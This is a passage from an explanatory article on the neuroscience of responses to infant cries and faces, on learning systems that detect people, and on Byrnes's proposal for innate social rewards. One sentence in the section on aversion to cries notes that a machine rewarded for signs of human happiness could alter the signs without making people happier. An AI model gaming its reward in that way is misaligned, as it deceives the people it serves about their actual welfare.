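Oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and in bonding with infants, is necessary for the learning. When the researchers blocked it, the auditory cortex did not come to respond to a wider range of calls, even though the mice had watched experienced mothers care for pups. Oxytocin therefore resembles the "learn now" signal that Morton and Johnson considered for faces, since without it the mice heard the same calls but learned less from them. The call itself does not seem to trigger that signal at first. *Oxytocin neurons enable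 social transmission of maternal behaviour* reports that in females without pups, the part of the hypothalamus that releases oxytocin did not respond directly to recorded calls. It became active during particular experiences while the females lived with a mother, when abandoned pups would be calling. The brain could learn to connect the call with care because the two kept occurring together.

According to *Knowledge About Sounds*, untrained mothers are attracted even to a plain 50-kilohertz tone in place of a cry, if it lasts long enough. Females that have never given birth acquire the same preference in about five days of helping a mother.

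However, females that fetch pups are not always attracted to pup calls. McRae, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, put females in an arena with one speaker playing pup calls and another playing white noise. Unlike earlier experimenters, they kept the smell of pups out of the arena. During the first two minutes, mothers preferred the speaker playing the calls. Females that had learned to fetch pups by living with a mother showed no significant preference, although each had fetched at least 70 per cent of the pups in an earlier test. They may have needed to smell or see a pup as well as hear it.

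McRae and colleagues describe the mothers' behaviour as innate and the other females' as learned. But the mothers had also raised two litters, while the other females had spent three to six days with one, so the difference could be due to practice. No group kept up a preference over ten minutes, which is reasonable if the animals never find a pup near the speaker.

NICHD, the US child-health institute that helped fund the study by Schiavo and colleagues, suggests that human parents, like mice, may be hard-wired to respond to certain cries and able to learn others. This is a guess based on mice, and the human evidence is harder to interpret because every adult has heard babies cry.

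### Fast responses in the human brain

In *Ready for action* (2013), Parsons, Young and colleagues recorded from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in the periaqueductal grey of four people to treat chronic pain. This midbrain region contributes to maternal behaviour in other animals. The patients heard 45 clips of babies, along with artificial sounds that had the same loudness, timing and overall range of frequencies. Three of them also heard distress calls from adults, cats and dogs.

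Activity in the periaqueductal grey differed between baby sounds and artificial sounds after 49 milliseconds, and between baby sounds and the adult and animal calls after 86 milliseconds. Electrodes in the thalamus of three patients showed no such differences. The patients pressed a button for an unrelated tone slightly faster when the surrounding sounds came from babies (775 milliseconds, compared with 831 for the control sounds), perhaps because the baby sounds made them more alert.

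The exact timing is doubtful. Parsons and colleagues compared the signals at about 500 points in the first 200 milliseconds, counted any difference with p below .01, and described no correction for the number of comparisons. A few differences could appear by chance, and reporting the first one biases the estimate towards an early time. The result needs repeating in more people, as they say.

The clips of babies included laughing and babbling as well as crying, and the analysis combined them. At most, then, it shows that the region responded to a baby making a noise, not to a baby needing help. Researchers have studied the perception of cries far more than that of laughter or babbling (*The GIVE Database*, 2026), so it is hard to say how specific any of these responses are to distress.

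*Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* compared how the brains of adults without children respond to the cries of babies and of other adults. The responses differed after 100 to 200 milliseconds in parts of the cortex involved in hearing, emotion and movement. The word "instinct" in the title goes beyond the evidence, because these adults had heard other people's children for decades and could have learned to respond differently.

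### Mothers in 11 countries

A response that is the same in very different cultures is less likely to be a local custom. In *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues (2017) filmed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries, including Cameroon, Japan, Argentina and Belgium. They filmed each mother at home for an hour with her five-and-a-half-month-old baby. They noted what she began to do within five seconds of the start of a cry and compared this with what she did at other times.

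They expressed the comparison as an odds ratio. As an invented example, suppose a mother starts to pick up her baby in 10 out of 100 periods just after a cry, and in 5 out of 100 other periods:

odds ratio = (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 2.1

A ratio above 1 means that crying makes the action more likely, but the mother may still not do it most of the time. This mother picks up her baby after only a tenth of its cries.

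In the combined sample, mothers were significantly more likely to pick up or talk to their baby within five seconds of a cry than at other times. They were less likely to kiss it, distract it, or feed and clean it. The average ratios followed this pattern in every country, though some were not statistically significant in the smaller samples. The five-second limit partly explains the low ratio for feeding, because a mother has to pick up a baby before she can feed it.

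The consistency across cultures could result from learning. Picking up a crying baby tends to calm it, and Bornstein and colleagues cite a randomised trial and a survey of more than 180 societies as evidence. Mothers everywhere would then discover the same remedy during the first five months, so the consistency is only weak evidence that their response is innate.

Brain scans of other mothers found activity in areas that prepare movement and speech. In 44 mothers in Shanghai, these areas responded to babies' cries, but also to babies' laughter and babbling and to a woman crying. Bornstein and colleagues think that cries are special because the activity they produced peaked further back, in a part more closely tied to carrying out actions. But this peak was only 3 millimetres behind the peak for babbling, which is weak evidence on its own. In a further experiment with twelve Italian women,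 the brains of mothers responded differently from those of women without children, which suggests that experience or the hormonal changes of motherhood affect the response.

Other comparisons of parents and non-parents have had mixed results. *Music training and empathy positively impact adults’ sensitivity to infant distress* lists studies in which parents found cries less unpleasant than non-parents did, and others in which the two groups gave similar ratings of a baby's distress or had similar heart rates.

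### Working out what is wrong

Once a parent has reached the baby, the cry gives little indication of what to do next. *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity* (2023) followed 24 babies at home for several months while their parents noted the apparent reason for each cry. Cries of hunger, discomfort and loneliness differed only slightly in sound, and not at all in pitch. The paper concludes that a cry indicates how distressed a baby is, but not why. Parents have to work out the cause from other evidence, such as how long ago the baby last ate.

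Pain may be an exception, but parents labelled only 0.2 per cent of the cries as pain, too few to analyse. *Adults learn to identify pain in babies' cries* (Corvin et al., 2022) studied pain directly, using cries from babies being bathed or vaccinated. Adults with no experience of babies did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of cry apart, but parents of young babies could do so even with a baby they did not know. Recognising pain in a cry therefore seems to depend on practice, although inexperienced adults can easily hear that a baby is upset.

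Pain also seems to make individual babies harder to recognise by their cries (Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues, 2024, *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*). A listener may therefore know that a cry of pain is urgent before knowing whose baby it is.

### Newborns who cry when others cry

Newborns are better subjects for testing whether the response to cries is inborn, because they have heard so few. In *Newborn's Response to the Cry of Another Infant*, Marvin Simner (1971) found that babies a few days old cried more at a recording of another newborn's cry than at white noise or an artificial cry. Sagi and Hoffman (1976) repeated the finding with one-day-olds in *Empathic Distress in the Newborn*. Their title reflects a popular interpretation that the babies felt an early form of empathy.

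In *Distress Crying in Neonates*, Martin and Clark (1982) added recordings of each baby's own cry. Calm newborns tended to start crying when they heard another newborn cry but hardly responded to their own cry. Newborns who were already crying kept crying when they heard another baby, and mostly stopped when they heard themselves. In *Can Newborns Discriminate Between Their Own Cry and the Cry of Another Newborn Infant?*, Dondi, Simion and Caltran (1999) found a similar difference in babies' facial expressions, even while the babies slept.

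These results count against one simple explanation based on learning, which is that a baby might come to associate the sound of crying with feeling bad because it always hears its own cry when it is upset. If so, its own cry should upset it the most. However, a baby may have got used to its own cry, in which case another baby's cry would be more disturbing just because it is new. It is also unclear whether babies recognise a recording of their own cry as their own voice, because it lacks the vibrations that reach a crying baby's ears through its skull.

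*Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?* (Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf, 2017) disputes the empathy interpretation, arguing that a cry may upset a baby because it is an unpleasant noise, without the baby sharing anyone's feelings. Playing white noise at the same volume does not settle this, because one sound can be much more unpleasant than another that is equally loud. A fairer comparison would use a machine-made sound that adults find as unpleasant as a cry.

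Even if newborns respond specifically to other newborns' cries, they only become distressed. They cannot help the other baby, and by crying too, they may compete with it for an adult's attention.

### Stopping the noise or helping the baby

Adults also find cries unpleasant. Researchers often ask listeners to rate this unpleasantness, and in *Perceptions of Infant Cry Sounds Among Tobacco and Cannabis Using Mothers* (2025), mothers rated three cries for how unpleasant, urgent and irritating they were. Learning to end an unpleasant noise does not by itself explain why parents help, because a listener can also end the noise by walking away, covering both ears or harming the baby.

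To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose silence is worth 10 to the listener, earplugs provide 8 of that, and each action takes some effort. In the last column, leaving the baby in distress also subtracts 6, whether or not the listener can still hear it.

| Action | Relief | Effort | Value if only the noise matters | Value if the baby's distress also matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
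| Comfort the baby | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Walk away | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Put in earplugs | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

A listener who only wants to stop hearing an infant's cries can walk away instead of helping. Critics of a proposal to reward machines for signs of human happiness have raised the same problem, that a machine can change the signs without making people happier.

A parent who only wants the crying to stop can act like one who wants to help the baby. In a small flat, the parent cannot walk away for long, and an ignored baby will still be crying when the parent comes back, while a fed one may sleep for three hours. Helping may therefore be the best way to get some peace. But this only works while helping is easier than the alternatives, and it gives the parent no reason to help a baby who is too weak to cry.

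Aversion to a cry can lead to care only if something first draws the listener towards the infant. The deer walked towards the speaker even though this made the sound louder. If they had simply moved to wherever the noise was fainter, they would have walked away. They must also have a tendency to approach, or have learned that the noise stops once they find a fawn.

In mice, the same pup call could lead an adult to care for the pup or to avoid or attack it. Earlier research had identified two opposing sets of brain regions for these responses. McRae and colleagues found that pup calls produced activity in both sets, and that the patterns differed between inexperienced females and mothers, with larger differences in the set for care. Their method shows which regions tended to be active together, so it cannot show which set was controlling the animal's behavior.

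The listener must also learn which actions work. A parent who has picked up a crying baby a hundred times has had many chances to learn that this often calms the baby, and that milk or a clean nappy is worth trying when it doesn't. The listener could learn much of this just from finding the sound unpleasant, because each success brings relief.

Relief when the crying stops cannot teach a parent to care about what happens out of earshot. For that, the parent must think of the baby as someone who is still hungry when the door is shut, and that must matter to them. A baby monitor would provide a simple test, because a parent who only wants quiet can switch it off. A parent who wants the baby to be well will go upstairs, and may also do so when a baby who usually cries at that hour is silent, even though there is no noise to escape.

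Batson and colleagues (1981) ran a comparable test with adults instead of babies in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* They had students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks, then asked if they would take her place. Some students were free to leave early, and others would have to keep watching. When leaving was easy, few of the students who believed she was unlike them agreed to help, but most of those who believed she was like them did. The students who believed she was unlike them behaved as though they wanted to escape an unpleasant sight. Psychologists disagree about whether the others acted for her sake or to avoid feeling guilty, but they clearly wanted more than to escape the sight.

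Finally, listeners need some restraint against harming the infant. Bornstein and colleagues note that crying sometimes triggers maltreatment, and that the urge to act on hearing a cry can lead to harm as well as kindness. The emotion that accompanies the urge probably matters. In the 2025 questionnaire, mothers reported how sad, anxious and angry the cries made them, but the three answers were added together. The combined score cannot show whether a cry produced sadness or anger, which could lead to very different treatment of a baby.

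### The attraction of a baby's face

Babies can also attract care by being pleasant to look at. In 1943, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that people respond instinctively to a set of features he called the baby schema. These include a large head with a domed forehead, large eyes set low in the face, round cheeks, short limbs and a soft surface. If adults enjoy looking at a baby, they have a reason to stay near it and keep it unharmed, which the cry does not give them.

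The baby schema affects adults. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers edited photographs of babies to enlarge the eyes and forehead and shrink the nose and mouth. Adults rated the edited babies as cuter and felt more motivated to look after them. Things other than babies can easily trigger the response, since people find puppies and even some cars cute for similar reasons.

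Whether this response is innate is less certain. Children aged three to six already look longer at faces with these features, but by then they have had years of picture books and soft toys. Babies prefer adults' faces to those of other babies, as the experiments on familiar faces found. Studies disagree about when older children begin to prefer infants to adults. One found the preference at ages 7 to 10, and another found it only at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. Kawaguchi and Waller conclude that it is uncertain whether the response develops with age or is relatively fixed.

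They also found no study testing whether other animals respond to this set of features in their own young. The features are not universal. In one set of photographs, kittens had smaller eyes relative to their faces than adult cats did.

However, some monkeys find the sight of an infant rewarding. Common marmosets learned to press a lever to see a model of a two-day-old marmoset. We lack this kind of evidence that newborn babies find faces rewarding. The experiment does not show which features the marmosets liked, though, or whether they had learned to like them.

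Cuteness is also a poor guide to which baby needs help. A cry gets stronger as a baby becomes more distressed, but a baby that is underweight, ill or premature may look less appealing than a healthy one. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which premature babies whom nurses rated more attractive did better. The nurses may have given these babies more attention, or the healthier babies may have looked better from the start.

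## Robots and simulated animals that learn from simple social cues

It is hard to tell what an inborn detector contributes to an animal's learning, because the brain contains so much else. Engineers can build a learner and compare what it learns with and without one crude cue. If it learns to recognise people with the cue, the cue is sufficient for that learner in those surroundings, though a brain might learn the same thing in another way.

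Several of the best examples date from 2003 to 2012, when computer vision was far weaker. Current programs recognise hands and faces much more accurately, but usually after training on enormous numbers of pictures. Two of the older systems learned from minutes of unlabelled video, which is closer to a baby's situation.

### Learning about hands from the things they move

Hands are hard to learn to recognize from video because they take up little of the picture and keep changing shape. *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) uses the fact that hands move things. Its program detects "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the picture reaches a still patch and leaves it changed.

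*Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (Harari, 2012) explains how the program finds these events. The program divides each video frame into small squares and flags a square if something moves in, something moves out again, and the square then looks different from before. For example, after a hand picks up a toy bear, the square that showed the bear shows only the table, so the program flags it without any concept of a hand, a bear or a table.

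In 15 minutes of video of people handling objects, the program detected 116 of the 128 times someone picked something up or put it down. It also raised 124 false alarms, mostly on other parts of the person's body or on objects that moved by themselves. For up to two seconds after each detection, the program followed what it had detected to collect more views of it. About two-thirds of the resulting 7,766 image patches came from sequences that began with a hand.

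Harari compared this cue with others on new videos, taking the 2,500 patches that each cue rated most highly:

| Cue | Patches that showed hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events, with tracking | 64.7% |
| Points that change sharply in both space and time | 38.1% |
| Fastest motion | 16.8% |
| Patches typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Visually conspicuous patches | 0.5% |
| Patches likely to contain an object | 0.2% |

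The comparison is slightly unfair to the motion cue because half of its patches came from a video of people walking about without handling anything, in which the mover detector found no events. But even if all of those patches were wrong, the motion cue was right only about 34 per cent of the time in the other video.

A hand recogniser trained on the mover patches at first detected little except hands that were grasping something. At the strictest setting, 97 per cent of its detections were hands, but it found only 2 per cent of the hands in the test videos. The program improved by combining two methods that learned from each other's detections. One recognised hands by their appearance, and the other by their position relative to the face and the rest of the body. If the second method found a hand making an unfamiliar thumbs-up at the end of an arm, the first could learn what a thumbs-up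 looks like. The first could then spot the gesture with the arm in a new position, and the second could learn that position.

After three rounds of this, the program could reliably find hands in 81 per cent of the area where they appeared, up from 22 per cent. It performed almost as well as a recogniser trained on labels made by people. Without either the tracking or the information about the body, nearly all the improvement came in the first round.

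Babies also see their own hands, so Harari trained another recogniser on video from cameras beside two adults' heads. At the same strict setting, only about 15 per cent of its detections of freely moving hands were correct, and it did even worse on hands handling objects. Watching other people's hands was much more useful in this system, although the videos of the adults' own hands lasted only about two minutes each.

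The program also used mover events to learn to estimate where people were looking. People usually look at an object just before they touch it. When the program detected a mover event, it went back to a frame 0.4 seconds before the middle of the event, found the person's face, and stored it with the direction from the face to the object. To estimate where a new person was looking, it found the ten stored faces most similar to theirs and averaged the directions, giving more weight to the closest matches.

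Harari tested this on eight people, each time training the program on seven and testing it on the eighth. The program's answer was within 20 degrees of the right direction 71 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for guessing. Two people who saw the same low-resolution pictures of faces scored 70 and 81 per cent.

The program did not need its hand recogniser to learn about gaze, because the mover events supplied the labels directly. But it did need a ready-made face detector, both to learn about gaze and to find hands from the position of the body. The model therefore shows how much a learner that can already find faces could learn from one additional crude cue, though it does not explain how a baby comes to find faces.

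### An "animate" label for newer networks

Ullman has continued this work with modern neural networks. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), Treger and Ullman used a task adapted from experiments on babies. An actor, such as a girl or a suitcase, goes to one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the network has to predict whether the actor will go left or right. The correct prediction is that a girl will go to the same object as before, while a suitcase will go to the same place.

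One network received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, and the other did not. With 320 training examples, the first network learned to predict perfectly, while the second reached about 80 per cent accuracy. With four times as many examples, the second still reached only 87 per cent. The label indicated which of the two rules applied, so the first network had much less to learn, though it still had to learn how animate things behave.

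A further experiment was fairer, because both networks saw extra frames in which the animate actors moved by themselves. One network first learned from 320 labelled examples to tell these actors from the others. It then learned the prediction task almost perfectly from 640 examples. The other network had to learn everything at once, and reached about 60 per cent with 640 examples, 74 per cent with twice as many, and 85 per cent with the largest set. An inborn detector might help a baby in the same way, by splitting one hard problem into two easier ones. However, the first network had extra labels as well as an easier problem.

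Treger and Ullman also gave a video version of the task to 200 people and to eight vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems trained on huge collections of pictures and text. These are the people's scores and those of the newest model from each of four companies:

| | Animate actors | Inanimate actors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% |
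| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% |

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have predicted that most actors would return to the same place, whether or not they were alive. But Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as people on both living and nonliving actors, although it was not trained specifically for this task. A learner can evidently pick up the distinction without a special cue if it has far more data than any baby receives.

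### Practising on three dots before birth

The mover model starts with a detector that its designers wrote. *Learning Innate Face Preferences* (Bednar and Miikkulainen, 2003) instead proposes that a baby's brain could learn its face detector before birth. Genes would specify a generator that produces simple patterns of activity inside the brain, and the visual cortex would learn from these patterns as it later learns from sight.

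A plausible candidate for the generator is the brainstem, which sends waves of activity to the visual cortex during rapid-eye-movement sleep. Developing embryos seem to spend much of their time in this kind of sleep. Nobody had measured what shape these waves make in the visual system, so Bednar and Miikkulainen assumed that they form three dots arranged like two eyes and a mouth.

Researchers simulated the retina, a pattern generator, the LGN, V1 and a higher visual area whose neurons each receive signals from a region large enough to contain a face. They trained V1 on 10,000 patterns of randomly placed discs, after which its neurons responded to edges at particular angles. They then trained the higher area on 10,000 patterns of three dots.

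The model learns by strengthening the connections between neurons that are active together. It then rescales each neuron's incoming connections so that their total strength stays the same:

new wᵢ = (wᵢ + α × xᵢ × y) ÷ Σⱼ (wⱼ + α × xⱼ × y)

Here wᵢ is the strength of a connection, xᵢ is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and α sets the speed of learning. As an invented example, suppose a neuron has two incoming connections of strength 0.5, and α is 0.2. If the neuron and the first sender are fully active and the second sender is inactive, the strengths become 0.7 and 0.5 before rescaling, and about 0.58 and 0.42 after it. After thousands of three-dot patterns, without labels or rewards, the neurons in the higher area responded most strongly to three dots.

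Bednar and Miikkulainen then showed the model photographs. The higher area responded to 137 of 150 pictures of men's faces (91 per cent) and to 15 of 348 presentations of natural scenes (4.3 per cent). The test was fairly easy, since the men posed against blank backgrounds at a fixed distance and the model could only detect faces of about one size. The model also responded in the wrong place in 27 per cent of the face pictures, and it responded to dog and monkey faces. Johnson and colleagues cite the work as a reason to doubt that purely sensory models could explain how newborns respond to realistic faces in complicated scenes.

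The model also reproduced every significant preference between drawn patterns in the newborn studies that Bednar and Miikkulainen simulated. Its predictions beyond those are less certain. For example, it predicts that babies will prefer three dots in the normal arrangement to a pattern with both eyes pushed to one side, although both are equally top-heavy. Turati and colleagues had already tested a similar comparison and found no significant preference in newborns.

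In this model the brain learns the template, but the information in the template is still inborn, because it is built into the generator of the training patterns instead of the detector. Bednar and Miikkulainen chose three dots because of Morton and Johnson's theory, and when they tried nine training patterns, training on three dots matched the newborn data best.

A simple generator could train a visual system much too complex for genes to wire directly. The same part of the cortex could also keep learning after birth, which would help explain how babies recognise their mothers within days. In preliminary simulations, a model trained on dots before "birth" learned real faces faster and more reliably than one without this training.

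Experiments on chicks hatched in the dark cannot rule out this kind of learning, because the brain still generates its own patterns in darkness. A preference learned this way would still be innate in Morton and Johnson's sense. The most direct test would be to record the shape of this activity in very young animals while they sleep.

### A robot that listens for replies

A response to a robot's sounds can serve as a crude, non-visual cue that a person is present. In *Learning about Humans During the First 6 Minutes of Life* (2006), Butko, Fasel and Movellan built a robot that looked like a baby and could detect such responses. Movellan had already shown that a humanoid robot could use them to detect people. Taking turns makes responses easier to detect, because a robot that never pauses cannot tell a reply from a noise that would have happened anyway. In *Detecting contingencies* (2010),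 Butko and Movellan argue that babies' turn-taking is also well suited to finding out whether a person is responding to them.

Members of the laboratory occasionally interacted with the robot while its camera took 30 pictures a second. The robot labelled each picture according to whether it was detecting a response at that moment. These labels were often wrong, since 30 per cent of the pictures labelled as containing a response showed no people and 5 per cent of the others did show people.

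The robot could learn from such poor labels because the errors weakened the pattern without hiding it. Suppose that some visual feature, such as a pair of dark patches, appears in a fraction a of the pictures with people and a fraction b of the pictures without. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the feature, it appears in these proportions:

- Pictures labelled "response": 0.70a + 0.30b
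- Other pictures: 0.05a + 0.95b

If a feature appears in a fraction a of pictures with people and a fraction b of those without, its frequency in the pictures labelled "response" and its frequency in the others differ by 0.65 × (a − b). For example, if the feature appears in 80 per cent of pictures with people and 10 per cent of those without, the robot finds it in 59 per cent of the pictures labelled "response" and 13.5 per cent of the others. A feature unrelated to people appears equally often in both groups. Learning could also work despite many mistakes by the mover detector, as long as they did not all look alike. But if most of the wrongly labelled pictures showed the same desk lamp, the robot might learn to detect the lamp.

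After less than six minutes of interaction, the robot could locate people in new pictures. It also preferred drawings of faces to other drawings, although it had never seen a drawn face. Butko and colleagues published this as a one-page abstract without accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how well the robot performed.

They conclude that experiments thought to show inborn knowledge of faces may really show very fast learning. The robot makes this more believable, since it learned in less time than the age of most of the youngest babies Goren and colleagues tested. But those babies had probably not spent their first minutes exchanging sounds with the delivery staff, who also wore masks. Fast learning also cannot explain why chicks that have never seen a face prefer one.

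The robot is better evidence about later learning. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe think babies find it rewarding when people respond to them. The robot shows that a visual system could also use the same kind of signal to learn which pictures contain people.

### Face detectors in networks with no social cue

Some neurons may respond to faces only because of how they happen to be connected. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) took AlexNet, a network designed to recognise objects, and gave its connections random strengths. They then showed the untrained network faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. Of the 43,264 units in its last feature-extracting layer, about 250 responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. No more than about 43 should have passed that test by chance.

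The face-preferring units in the random network also preferred faces that the researchers had not used to find them. They responded much less to scrambled faces, so their preference depends on how the features are arranged and not just on the presence of eyes, noses or skin. But other units in the same network preferred other kinds of object, such as flowers. A large enough collection of random detectors will contain some that are useful for almost any purpose.

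Baek and colleagues found the face units by showing the network pictures they already knew were faces. A baby's brain would have to find them some other way, and genes could not specify their location, because random connections put the units in different places in each brain. This is another case of the symbol grounding problem, which an inborn detector could solve by being active at the same time as the right units, much as in the proxy matching that a commenter suggested to Turner. Random wiring might then give the brain a head start in learning about faces, but it would not make a baby turn towards a face.

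A network that has learned about objects needs little more training to detect faces. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on pictures in which every human face was blurred. They retrained only the last layer of each, using 12,880 pictures of faces and about as many of objects. All five could then tell new faces from new objects more than 97 per cent of the time.

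The networks also made some of the mistakes that people make. They classified 13 to 20 per cent of pictures of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of ordinary objects. Their accuracy was also 5 to 8 percentage points lower for upside-down faces than for upright ones, but generally no lower for upside-down objects. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of face-specific processing like that in humans. A simpler explanation is that the networks only had to choose between "face" and "object". An upside-down face looks less like the faces in the training pictures, whereas an upside-down chair still doesn't look like a face.

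The study shows that an object-recognition system can supply nearly everything face detection requires, except labels for which pictures are faces. An inborn detector could supply those labels. The result therefore counts against the need for an elaborate inborn face system, but not against the need for a crude one.

### Simulated chicks that look for surprises

Justin Wood's laboratory has built simulated animals that start without a social cue or labels. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) put several bird-like agents together in a virtual white room. Each one saw the room through a camera on its head and could move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay still.

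The agents' only reward was a form of curiosity. Part of each agent's network tried to predict what it would see after its next movement. If x̂ is the predicted description of the next view and x is the actual one, the reward grows with the size of the error:

error = ‖x̂ − x‖²

Moving carried a small penalty, so the agents gained nothing by moving at random. Looking at other agents brought more reward than looking at the walls, because the other agents were harder to predict. The agents came to recognise and approach one another, including in more realistic and visually complex surroundings.

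Lee and colleagues report this result for agents that learn during a critical period, a limited window early in life. Without that limit, the attraction would probably fade as the agents got better at predicting each other. The designers also supplied the critical period, though it contains no information about what other animals look like.

This resembles the way a real chick imprints on whatever large object moves nearby, but it does not explain why inexperienced chicks prefer a stuffed hen to a box when both are rotating. The white room contained little besides the other agents to be curious about. A curious agent might also become attached to a flickering screen if the screen were harder to predict than the other agents.

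Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared such agents more directly with real chicks in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. They raised chicks in chambers, raised agents in virtual copies of those chambers, and gave both the same tests. The agents developed preferences resembling imprinting, but they were far worse than the chicks at recognising objects and varied much more in what they learned. A chick's brain must have something the agents lacked that makes its learning more reliable, but this experiment does not show whether that is an inborn detector of animals or a better visual system.

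### What each system started with

None of these systems began with nothing, and the ones without a social cue had other help:

| System | What the designers supplied | What it learned from | What it acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harari | Mover detector, tracking, face detector | Minutes of unlabelled video | Finding hands and judging gaze |
| Bednar and Miikkulainen | Simulated visual cortex, generator of three-dot patterns | 20,000 generated patterns | A response to face-like patterns |
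| Butko and colleagues | Detector of responses to its sounds | Under six minutes with people | Locating people |
| Baek and colleagues | Network with random connections | Nothing | Some units that prefer faces |
| Zhao and colleagues | Network trained on objects, labels for faces | About 12,900 pictures of faces and as many of objects | Telling faces from objects |
| Lee and colleagues | Curiosity reward, critical period | Life in a room with other agents | Approaching the other agents |

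An inborn cue saves the most data when the thing to be learned matters to the animal but does not stand out. Hands are the clearest example, since the general-purpose cues that Harari tried mostly picked out other things. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording make a similar argument in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. They doubt that any general learning method would teach a child what it needs to know in the right order. They suggest that a part of the brain might first learn to detect faces from a crude rule, such as two dots above a line, and then learn to tell expressions apart using signals from areas concerned with social reward.

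A learner can manage without an inborn social cue if its surroundings draw its attention to other agents. In Lee and colleagues' white room, the most interesting things were always other agents. A baby whose parents keep leaning over its cot is in a fairly similar position. A learner can also manage if it has labels from elsewhere, like Zhao and colleagues' networks, or a vast amount of data, like the vision-language models. A chick has neither, so it needs an inborn cue to keep it from spending its first days following a bush moving in the wind.

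### Recognising people without valuing them

Most of these systems learned to recognise people or parts of people, but nothing in their design gave people any special value. Harari's program would detect a person's hands equally well whether the person was drowning or picking up a cup. Butko and colleagues stress that nobody told their robot that people were particularly relevant. A designer who wanted such a system to seek people out would have to connect its recogniser to a reward, as Byrnes proposes the brain does.

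Lee and colleagues' agents sought each other out only because other agents were hard to predict. An injured agent thrashing on the floor would probably be harder to predict than a healthy one sitting still, which would give the others more reason to watch it but not to help it.

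## Byrnes's proposal for building social rewards from crude detectors

The programs and robots learned to recognise people, but nothing made them care what happened to those people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, has proposed how a brain could get from recognising people to caring about them. In his proposal, inherited circuits use crude detectors to train predictors, then use the predictors to turn other people's feelings into rewards. Byrnes set out the problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) and gave a much fuller answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He last revised the preprint version in May 2026.

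Byrnes hopes that programmers could give an AI similar rewards, so that it would value people's welfare as an end in itself. But the proposal is a hypothesis about the human brain, and he is much surer of some parts than of others:

| Part of the proposal | Byrnes's confidence in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The brain has inherited circuits that steer circuits which learn | "Rock-solid" |
| Inborn detectors respond to conspecifics | "Rock-solid" |
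| Predictors learn which thoughts go with the detectors' signals | "Rock-solid" |
| Attention controls when the predictors learn | Feels "pretty good" about it |
| The brain briefly reads out other people's feelings | Feels "pretty good" about it, but less so |
| A particular circuit produces compassion and spite | Speculative, and "oversimplified at best" |

These are Byrnes's own ratings, and other researchers would dispute some of them. Carruthers, for example, gives a larger role to inherited structure in the parts of the brain that learn.

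### Circuits that learn and circuits that do not

In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain to the Learning Subsystem, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He thinks its connections start out random, so its first outputs are no more useful than a twitch. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that genes specify. Byrnes compares these to the rules in tax software, which attach a certain form whenever a company is in a certain state.

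Some of the rules act directly on the body. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Other rules train the Learning Subsystem, for example by sending it primary reward. Byrnes thinks squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status mainly because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

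On this account, the Steering Subsystem needs its own way to process input from the eyes and ears. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but genes cannot wire the neurons that learn this to the circuit for running away. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a superior colliculus as well as a visual cortex.

Social instincts are harder to explain because no simple pattern of light or sound corresponds to an insult or a compliment. Knowing roughly where the cortex handles speech does not help much. Byrnes points out that you may react very differently to hearing that Xiu thinks you are cute than to hearing that Fang does, even though both involve the same kinds of data. This is an example of the symbol grounding problem.

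### The "thinking of a conspecific" flag

Byrnes starts with crude detectors for the sight, sound, smell and touch of conspecifics (members of the same species). He argues that nearly all animals must have such detectors, because they have innate ways of mating with, fighting and caring for their own kind. He proposes that all these detectors switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

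Chicks approached a stuffed polecat, which suggests that such detectors may respond to animals in general. This need not matter much, as long as most of the animals a young creature meets are members of its own species.

A detector alone would switch on the flag only when someone was present. Byrnes therefore adds a "short-term predictor", a small circuit that receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict the flag. It strengthens its connections to neurons that help it predict correctly and weakens the others. After enough training, its output can switch on the flag without the detector. Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain why people become nervous both when they see a spider and when someone tells them there is one behind them.

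This helps solve the symbol grounding problem, because genes only have to specify where the predictor's output goes, not which neurons will represent your sister.

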